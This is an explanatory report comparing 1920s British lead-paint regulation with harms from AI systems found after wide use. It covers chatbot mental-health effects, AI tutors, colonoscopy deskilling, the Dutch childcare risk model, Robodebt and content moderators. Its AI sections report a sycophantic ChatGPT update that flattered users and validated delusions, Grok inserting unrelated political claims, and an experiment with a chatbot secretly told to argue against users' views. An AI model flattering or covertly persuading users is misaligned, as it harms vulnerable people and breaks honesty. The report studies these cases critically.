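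The evidence on substitutes had moved in favour of lead. Sir Frank Baines, the director of works at the Office of Works, needed to save money and wanted to repaint buildings less often. Almost all of his 50 or 60 maintenance officials told him that the zinc paint was cracking and flaking. Committee members inspected government buildings in London and found the outdoor paint in poor condition, while lead paint on a school from 1916 had lasted well. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the committee could not establish that the zinc paint had been of good quality. Butterworth, a master painter, had stocked good leadless paint before the war in case of a ban, but had gone back to lead.

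The committee refused to support a total ban but recommended that Britain adopt the convention's indoor ban. *Danger of Lead Paints*, a 1923 article in New Zealand's *Evening Star*, quotes the committee as saying it was "by no means satisfied" that anyone had studied the alternatives enough. The committee asked for a technical commission to test them.

### Waterproof sandpaper

When Norman's committee began work, some members watched trials of wet rubbing with ordinary sandpaper. The results were promising, but the paper wore out too fast. Witnesses also objected that wet rubbing would cost more, leave grit in mouldings and make walls slow to dry, and that older painters would not want to change.

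Then manufacturers introduced a waterproof sandpaper, which let painters wipe the surface with a wet cloth and rub it smooth without raising dust. Rubbing down was the most dangerous part of the job. A witness named Klein had measured 5.7 milligrams of lead per cubic metre of air near workers' mouths during dry rubbing, compared with 0.1 during wet rubbing. The national federation of building employers accepted that dry rubbing was no longer necessary, provided there was enough of the new paper.

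The government then chose to regulate lead paint rather than ban it for adult men. Mackenzie explains that the government had been warned that a ban would damage trade, and that nobody had yet tested whether regulation could protect painters. The Home Secretary told the House of Commons that the policy was an experiment and that he would ban lead paint if it failed.

The Lead Paint (Protection against Poisoning) Act of 1926 gave the Home Secretary the power to make the rules. It was weaker than the 1921 international convention on indoor painting because it still allowed white lead there. It added little on outdoor painting, which the convention already said should be regulated. The Act also barred women and anyone under eighteen from painting buildings with lead paint, with some exceptions, including women already in the trade. The government had done much the same in white lead factories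 in 1898, when it removed women from the work and left men to do it.

### Who supported the rules?

At Mackenzie's inquiry in 1927, the people closest to house painting broadly accepted the draft rules, but for different reasons. The painters' union still wanted a ban and did not believe regulation would work, but promised to help enforce it. The master painters thought the rules could probably eliminate lead poisoning if inspectors enforced them strictly and exempted nobody. Elizabeth Abbott, who represented women decorators, wanted good rules so that more women could eventually return to the work safely.

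The white lead manufacturers also asked for rigid enforcement. Harney, who represented them, had played down the risk in Parliament three years earlier. But the Home Secretary's threat meant that they could lose their product altogether if painters kept falling ill, which gave them a reason to want the rules to succeed.

Most of the opposition came from railways, shipbuilders and engineering firms, whose own workers painted their premises. They won several changes:

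- **Iron and steel.** Water causes steel to rust, so the railways wanted to go on cleaning it dry with scrapers and wire brushes. Two Home Office inspectors tested the air and found that a man wire-brushing indoors could inhale more lead in a short spell than was safe for a whole day. Mackenzie allowed the practice anyway, as a temporary measure, because nobody had traced a case of poisoning to it.
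- **Occasional painters.** Labourers who painted only now and then got lighter rules, because the employers argued that lead poisoning came from long exposure.
- **Time to wash.** The draft gave painters five minutes to wash before meals and before going home. The firms said that this would cost them an hour's work per man each week and unsettle the other workers, and Mackenzie left it to employers and unions to negotiate.

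The decision on steel relied on a lack of known cases in a group whose cases the Home Office was unlikely to hear about. The inspectors' measurements were better evidence, and they supported the opposite decision.

The final rules, *The Lead Paint Regulations, 1927* (Statutory Rules and Orders, 1927), came into force on 1 October 1927. They banned dry rubbing down on everything except iron and steel, and dry sandpapering on all surfaces. White lead had to arrive as a paste or as finished paint. An employer who allowed dry rubbing broke the rules unless he could prove that the old paint contained no lead, which mattered because most painted surfaces in the country probably contained it.

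An occasional painter was someone whose ordinary job did not include painting and who painted buildings for no more than 26 working days a year. His employer did not have to give him washing facilities or a health leaflet, and he did not have to wear overalls, but the ban on dry rubbing still applied. This distinction was reasonable because dust from dry rubbing could poison a man within weeks, while the other precautions dealt with smaller risks.

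The provision for medical examinations was much weaker. An employer had to arrange them only if the Chief Inspector found an excessive amount of lead poisoning among his painters. Very few firms could have met that condition, because very few had more than one reported case in five years. A house painter, unlike a white lead worker, usually had to become ill before a doctor examined him.

The Act's effect on painters is hard to measure, partly because compulsory notification under it began only nine months before the ban on dry rubbing. A rise in reported cases after that could mean that more painters were falling ill or only that more doctors were reporting them. Painters who had breathed lead dust for twenty years would also go on dying of it even if their exposure stopped. Klein's measurements are good evidence that the rules could work if painters followed them, but they don't show how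 many painters did so in private houses, where inspectors seldom went.

### The United States

The United States did not ban lead in household paint until 1978, nearly seventy years after the French law. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission limited lead to 0.06 per cent of dried paint by weight, mainly to protect children. By that time titanium dioxide had replaced white lead in most American house paint, so the ban cost manufacturers far less than it would have in the 1920s. The ban did not remove old paint from walls, so painters who sanded older houses could still breathe lead dust.

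### What was decisive?

Unions did much to make a ban politically possible, especially in France, but they did not decide the outcome elsewhere. German and British painters also asked for a ban but got rules about dust instead.

Better statistics did not lead to stricter laws for painters. The 1915 and 1923 committees agreed that lead poisoning was a serious danger to painters, but the 1923 committee recommended a weaker law despite having stronger evidence of the danger. They disagreed mainly about whether zinc paint could survive outdoors and whether painters could give up dry sandpaper. Once officials accepted that the harm was real, their recommendations depended more on the practical alternatives than on the number of cases. Statistics were more useful in the factories, where inspectors could use them to see which trades and works needed attention.

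Waterproof sandpaper made the British rules workable, but it does not fully explain why the government dropped the indoor ban. Norman's committee knew about the sandpaper in February 1923 and recommended the ban anyway. In June 1924 a Labour government was still arguing for the ban in the House of Commons. Labour lost power that autumn, and a Conservative government passed the 1926 Act. The sandpaper gave ministers reluctant to ban white lead a credible alternative, which their predecessors in 1915 had not had.

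## Which harms to users of AI products were found only after wide use?

In 1923 a British committee could debate sandpaper and zinc paint because it was already satisfied that lead was poisoning painters. Researchers who study AI products are mostly still trying to establish whether the products harm users. The clearest case of a fault discovered after release is an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after introducing it to a service with about 500 million users. No one knows how many users it harmed. Researchers have also measured declines in students' learning and doctors' skill, but the main trials of AI tutors have had conflicting results, and the evidence on skill comes mostly from one study of 19 doctors. In an eight-week test of whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views, the effect was close to zero.

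### Chatbots and mental health

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a journal editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. Both concerns were therefore public before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025.

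OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made its model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them on several measures, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Among other changes, the April update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often favor answers that agree with them. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main measure, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

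The model complimented users excessively and, worse, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions.

OpenAI came close to catching the sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small group of users, who liked it, but asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery because most people like being flattered. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company weighed their concern against users' apparent preference for the update. It released the update, and a week later admitted that this had been "the wrong call".

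OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the model's sycophancy obvious, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. The figure of 500 million users comes from Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

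Doctors recognised the harm from white lead, and then counted some of it, before governments acted. OpenAI went back to the earlier version within days, before anyone had counted the people affected or established that the update had made anyone ill. That was sensible, because going back had little downside.

The model's behaviour changed with the update and improved when OpenAI removed it, which is strong evidence that the update caused the change. The rollback is much weaker evidence about users' health. Reports of alarming replies record what users read, but not whether their health got worse afterwards, and everyone had the update for only about three days.

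OpenAI published figures on its users six months later. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress in their conversations in a given week. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the percentages can be turned into rough numbers of people:

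| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows overlap because one person could show several of these signs. OpenAI's count of 560,000 covered people whose messages contained possible signs of illness, whatever their reason for using ChatGPT. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* instead described them as users "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help".

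The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, it would still flag about 400,000 healthy people out of 800 million, which is most of the estimated 560,000. OpenAI gave a similar warning and explained that it had to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The software presumably missed other cases, such as people who hid their distress, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

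Even exact figures would count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. Among 800 million users, some will always be psychotic or suicidal, and some of those will type their thoughts into a chatbot however it replies. A few may be better off for it. Emotional attachment is slightly different because nobody becomes attached to ChatGPT without using it, but the attachment may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

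Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are more like Bright's disease than painters' colic, because many people have them without any exposure to the suspected cause. Researchers therefore need to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or the same users before and after a change in the model, to separate harm caused by the chatbot from distress they already had.

Chat logs provide a word-for-word record of the exposure, which painters' doctors never had. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI and relied heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT. A log can show that a chatbot gave dangerous replies to someone plainly at risk, and a court might hold a company liable on that basis, but the log can't show what the person would have done without those replies. Lawsuits also can't show how common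 such deaths are, because families sue over the worst outcomes and many never sue.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained its default model, by then GPT-5, with the help of more than 170 clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's answers in difficult conversations with those of GPT-4o. They found 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers about severe mental illness, 52 per cent fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer in conversations that suggested emotional reliance.

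In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental illness, the new version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 27 per cent does not describe ordinary use. But the previous version had been publicly available for weeks before OpenAI published that score. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, describes the tests for mental health and emotional reliance as new.

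These tests measure the quality of replies, not their effects on the people who read them. The clinicians often disagreed about the replies, with agreement of 71 to 77 per cent. Fewer bad answers probably mean less harm, but the figures can't be used to estimate how much less.

### Learning with AI tutors

Almost as soon as students could use chatbots, educators expected them to damage learning. In 2023 Khan Academy, a non-profit teaching website, launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor designed to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that supports this design. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more mathematics practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. By the time the experiment appeared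 in a journal in 2025, students had been able to get full answers from chatbots at home for more than two years.

The University of Maryland looked for harm before it gave its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to study the assistant first. In autumn 2025, Liu's team randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses.

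*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that students with access to the AI assistant finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it. That drop would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

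A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, suggests how access to the tutor might have lowered grades. About 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11 per cent involved practice or preparing for tests, and fewer than 1 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university as among others.

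Within days, Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, pointed out a serious problem with this explanation. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, noted that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those used it for only one session. Most use was in one or two science and technology courses.

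A few questions to a chatbot can hardly explain the average loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses. If only the 15 per cent who used the assistant lost anything, their average loss must have been nearly two standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent.

Something else probably explains most of the difference. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 15 instructors in each, chance could have given one group stricter markers or teachers who set fewer online tasks. The result across all courses was also not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Instructors may also have taught differently once their course had an AI assistant. In that case the assistant would have done harm without students using it, but the trial provides little direct evidence of this.

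The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. The assistant answered questions directly unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. Students in both groups could presumably use public chatbots too, so the trial measured the effect of adding one more chatbot rather than the effect of chatbots in general.

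Three other randomised trials reported in 2026 found gains. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a teaching mode in the Gemini chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low spent two years testing Khanmigo in Tennessee. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes.

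| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates at one US university | Optional course assistant, usually set to answer directly | −0.37 (same-course sections), −0.29 (all courses) |
| Google | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of maths lessons, led by a teacher | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools | Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo one click away | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
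| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Coaching, role-play and other tools that instructors designed | +0.26 to +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the aim of each lesson, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 per cent. Google was testing its own product, but it paid an outside firm to set the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49, and it reflects the whole lesson plan, including the pair work and discussion, not the software alone.

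Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged this as a problem in Google's announcement of the results, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. A tool that helps pupils on average can still leave weaker pupils further behind their classmates.

The Tennessee pupils had Khanmigo in daily remedial sessions, with time to use it and a teacher at hand, but they rarely asked it for help. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days he practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which he made a mistake. The pupils' gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy exercises without AI. Three years after the launch, Khan Academy's leaders conceded that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned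 it to start automatically. They had learned after wide use that the product did very little, which was disappointing but did not injure its users.

The result from Li and colleagues most directly challenges the one from Maryland, because it also concerns university students and covers whole terms. They randomly chose which classes would get AI tools at once and which would wait a term, then compared each class's exam results with its own results from earlier years. They counted only exams that students took without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. These exams measure students' knowledge better than final grades, which may include homework. But nearly all the classes were in applied science, mathematics and similar subjects, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked.

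Li and colleagues attribute the gains to letting instructors design the tools themselves. That may be right, but instructors at Maryland could also choose the course materials and the tutoring mode, and most did not change the mode. Freedom to adapt a tool probably helps little unless instructors have the time and technical help to do it, which the 19-university trial provided.

Taken together, the trials suggest that students who let an unrestricted chatbot solve their practice problems learn less from the practice, even though their work looks better at the time. Teachers can therefore easily miss the harm until the exam. The trials do not support the broader view that AI tutors generally harm learning.

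### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

A professional who works with AI every day may also get worse at working without it. Colonoscopy is a good test case because hospitals already measure how well doctors do it. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's examinations that find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop a cancer that the examination should have prevented.

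Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen while a doctor performs a colonoscopy. American regulators authorised the first such system in April 2021. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), a review of the research, concludes from many randomised trials that doctors find more adenomas while using it. Most of the extra adenomas are very small, and nobody yet knows whether removing them prevents deaths.

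Doctors had discussed the possibility of losing skill for years before anyone measured it. The measurement came from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced the software. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025) was already citing their results in February 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the final figures. Budzyń's team looked only at examinations that doctors did without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after:

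| Period | Examinations without AI | Examinations that found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the software | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The difference means that about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that a doctor would have found before the software arrived but missed afterwards. The 19 doctors were all experienced. The patients bore the risk, although they had never used the software.

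The decline is unlikely to be pure chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It is much less certain that AI caused it, because the team did not assign doctors or patients at random. The two periods fell in different seasons. Once the centres had the software, staff may also have used it more for some kinds of patient than others, which would have changed the mix of people in the unassisted group. The decline remained after the team adjusted for some of these differences, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

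The speed of the decline is another reason for caution. The detection rate fell by a fifth in three months, which seems too fast for experienced doctors to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They may have paid less attention when no software was prompting them, which would be just as bad for a patient examined that day but might be easier to reverse.

*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature and found no other direct evidence of lost skill. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of improved skill: doctors who had trained with the software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented individuals could account for the result. Software could also help beginners learn what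 to look for while making experts less vigilant.

A Norwegian group has studied the same question by following doctors with different levels of experience. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) measures the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least five millimetres. Not every polyp is an adenoma, so the trial does not exactly replicate the Polish study. According to the paper, there is little evidence on whether the software improves or erodes doctors' skill. The paper also mentions an early response from the profession, a European training curriculum on using AI safely in these examinations.

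### Covert political persuasion

Some feared exposures turn out to do little harm, as Goadby found when he tested fresh paint for lead vapour. A similar fear about chatbots is that a company could secretly instruct one to promote the company's political views, and that users would absorb them over months of ordinary conversation. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Experiments had already shown that chatbots can be very persuasive, but nearly all those experiments had paid people to discuss politics.

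Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the fear under more realistic conditions. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

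The eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a simple question about supporting a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect is compatible with no effect.

One reason was that participants seldom saw the message. They chose what to talk about, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

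The covert arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimated it at 0.068 standard deviations for people who received at least one, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more arguments but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

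The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open persuasion. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, while many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. In a separate test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media shifted users' opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

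The covert group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this on a large scale would risk losing customers, and outsiders could detect the bias by asking the chatbot the same questions before and after a change.

The experiment covers one issue over eight weeks, and the researchers chose one on which few Americans have firm opinions. They expected that to make persuasion easier, so a covert campaign about a well-known candidate would probably achieve even less. On the other hand, they only instructed the chatbot, without training it to be persuasive, and they told it to be discreet. A company less worried about discovery could have its chatbot raise politics more often and argue at greater length. Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election.

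## Which people harmed by AI systems are easiest to overlook?

The easiest people to overlook are probably those who miss out on something, such as extra medical care or a first job, because of an AI system. They have no letter or dismissal notice to complain about, while a parent falsely accused of benefit fraud at least knows about the accusation. People who dislike a chatbot can stop using it, but parents whose benefit claims go through a government risk model and patients whom a hospital ranks by software never chose those systems.

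### The Dutch childcare scandal

From 2005 the Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked the claims later. If a parent could not document everything, the authority demanded the whole year's money back, and it could go back five years. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough to trigger this demand. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, says in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that some families had received about €30,000 in a year and had to repay all of it over an error involving a much smaller sum.

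Software helped choose which parents officials examined. A "risk classification model" scored each application on several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications, so its scoring could change without a programmer changing it. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores, but if a score was high, it suspended payments and passed the file to an official, who could not see why the score was high. Amnesty International dates the model to 2013, but the Venice Commission places it in a computer system introduced in 2011.

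Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal, which seems right. Most of the financial damage came from the all-or-nothing rule, which applied to parents no matter how officials had found them. An anti-fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it assumed 80 per cent of recipients were "bad". The team's best-known investigation, of a childminding agency, found no fraud.

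Under another crude rule, which needed no machine learning, the authority recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence by default if it had flagged a parent as a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back. The parent could then no longer repay in instalments. Between 2012 and 2019 some 25,000 to 35,000 people received this label, which was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases.

The risk model made foreign citizens more likely to come under suspicion, and the rules were so harsh that suspicion was ruinous. Under milder rules, a parent with a wrong score might have lost only a few weeks and had to do some paperwork. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the whole affair to the algorithm, which understates the responsibility of the officials and judges.

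Parents in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal noticed the harm first. Some won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. That same year the tax authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned of serious problems in an internal memo. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (DutchNews, 2021) reported that the Council of State also apologised.

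The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and took on €887 million of parents' debts. A flat payment spares people from proving each loss, but officials still have to work out who qualifies. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 people who were not really victims had received the money, despite warnings from officials. Poor records probably contributed, since the authority often hadn't recorded why it suspected someone.

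Redress is still going on. A February 2026 progress report from the Dutch Ministry of Finance covers further schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

### Risk scores since the scandal

The office that compensates the parents now uses algorithms to sort their cases. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the software makes only a first selection, and an employee reviews every case. But the register also lists the risk that the software will misclassify parents in complicated situations, who might then wait longer for a decision. These parents probably include some of the people the scandal hurt most.

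Five years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government, the Netherlands was still arguing about whether officials should use data to choose suspects. Dutch police gave up CAS, a system for predicting crime, in February 2026 (NL Times, *benefits scandal* page). In May a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page).

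Outsiders have trouble checking such systems. In 2017 Rotterdam introduced a machine-learning model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, to score everyone on welfare for fraud risk. 1619 Education lists age, gender and ability in Dutch among the traits the model used. The city had trained it on people it had already investigated, so any bias in how they were chosen could carry over into the scores. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the data, model file and code behind a welfare risk system, which a claimant with thirty days to answer a letter could not have done.

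The results of these checks are hard to judge without a comparison. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of one Danish model, which looked for claimants who had secretly moved abroad, were not fraud (Fortune, 2024). That is a high rate of false suspicion, but officials choosing cases by hand might do no better. The objection to using citizenship in the scores would stand either way, because the people investigated would still be disproportionately foreign.

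### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, without machine learning. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaging her earnings over the year would give A$500 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, although she had reported her income accurately. The method was wrong for anyone with irregular earnings, which are common among people who move on and off benefits.

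Under the scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts. Many could see that the debts were false, but officials took far longer to accept this. A class action began in November 2019. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts it had based on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, as APRA (2024) recounts in its overview of the later public inquiry.

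That inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that the commission also found that public servants had tried to mislead the ombudsman. The Dutch ombudsman had at least been able to publish an accurate warning in 2017. RNZ (2025) reports a finding that Robodebt caused multiple suicides.

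Most of the 2020 Robodebt settlement, which SBS puts at A$1.8 billion, was the cancellation of debts that people had never owed. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* lists A$751 million in refunds and A$112 million in interest. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence against senior officials. RNZ puts the total for repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

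People had to register to receive a share of the new money. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* page gives 15 May 2026 as the last date for late registrations. Anyone who had moved house or stopped opening letters from the government could easily have missed the deadline.

### A health algorithm

Patients may never get a letter telling them what an AI system decided about them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software scored patients, and people with complicated illnesses could get more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments if their score was high enough.

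The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the theory that sicker people cost more. It did not use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The software therefore underestimated their needs. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

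Neither a Black patient who missed out nor her doctor had reason to suspect the software. The bias appeared only when researchers compared its scores with medical records for thousands of people, much as the extra kidney deaths among painters had appeared only in mortality tables.

The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by such tools. Nobody seems to have traced or compensated the patients who had gone without the extra care.

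### Moderators and data labellers

Content moderators review posts and remove the ones that break a platform's rules. Data labellers mark up the text, pictures and video that AI systems learn from. The jobs overlap, because a moderator's decisions can also become training data. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, a Kenyan investigation based on court records, describes moderators who did both jobs for Sama, a contractor to Facebook's owner, Meta.

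Nathan Nkunzimana, a former content moderator, spent eight hours a day reviewing graphic material while colleagues sometimes screamed or cried. By June 2023, he was among nearly 200 former workers suing Meta and Sama, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*. The Standard reports that more than 140 former moderators in Kenya have been diagnosed with conditions such as severe post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety or major depression.

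If all of those people are part of the lawsuit, about seven in ten claimants have a diagnosis. The share among all moderators is probably lower, since people who are ill have more reason to sue. Some may also have experienced violence before they took the job. Still, more than 140 serious diagnoses from one company's operation in one country is a lot, even if the total number of moderators is unknown.

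The courts have not yet decided whether the work caused the illness. Facebook settled with moderators in the United States in 2020. Meta argued that the workers in Kenya could not sue it there because it was not based in the country. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, but in February 2026 the employment court postponed a ruling and delayed the trial again, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

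The Kenyan evidence does not apply to everyone who labels data. Drawing boxes around cars in street photographs is dull but not traumatic work. Labellers who sort descriptions of child abuse so that a chatbot will refuse to produce them probably face risks more like a moderator's.

### Did AI shrink the call centres?

Call-centre workers may lose their jobs to AI without ever using it. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, found the first sustained fall in employment since the firm's figures began in 2009. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* reports that Goldman Sachs economists compared employment with its earlier trend. But the industry is still adding jobs in the Philippines, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026).

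| Place | Comparison | Call-centre employment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | With the peak in December 2023 | 5.3% lower | Revelio Labs |
| United States | With its earlier trend | 39% lower | PYMNTS |
| Canada | With its earlier trend | 33% lower | PYMNTS |
| Germany | With its earlier trend | 27% lower | PYMNTS |
| Philippines | With a year earlier | About 4% higher, at 1.68 million | Ayeng |

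The Goldman figures look so much worse partly because their baseline is a trend of continued growth. An industry that stops growing falls below its trend even if it dismisses no one.

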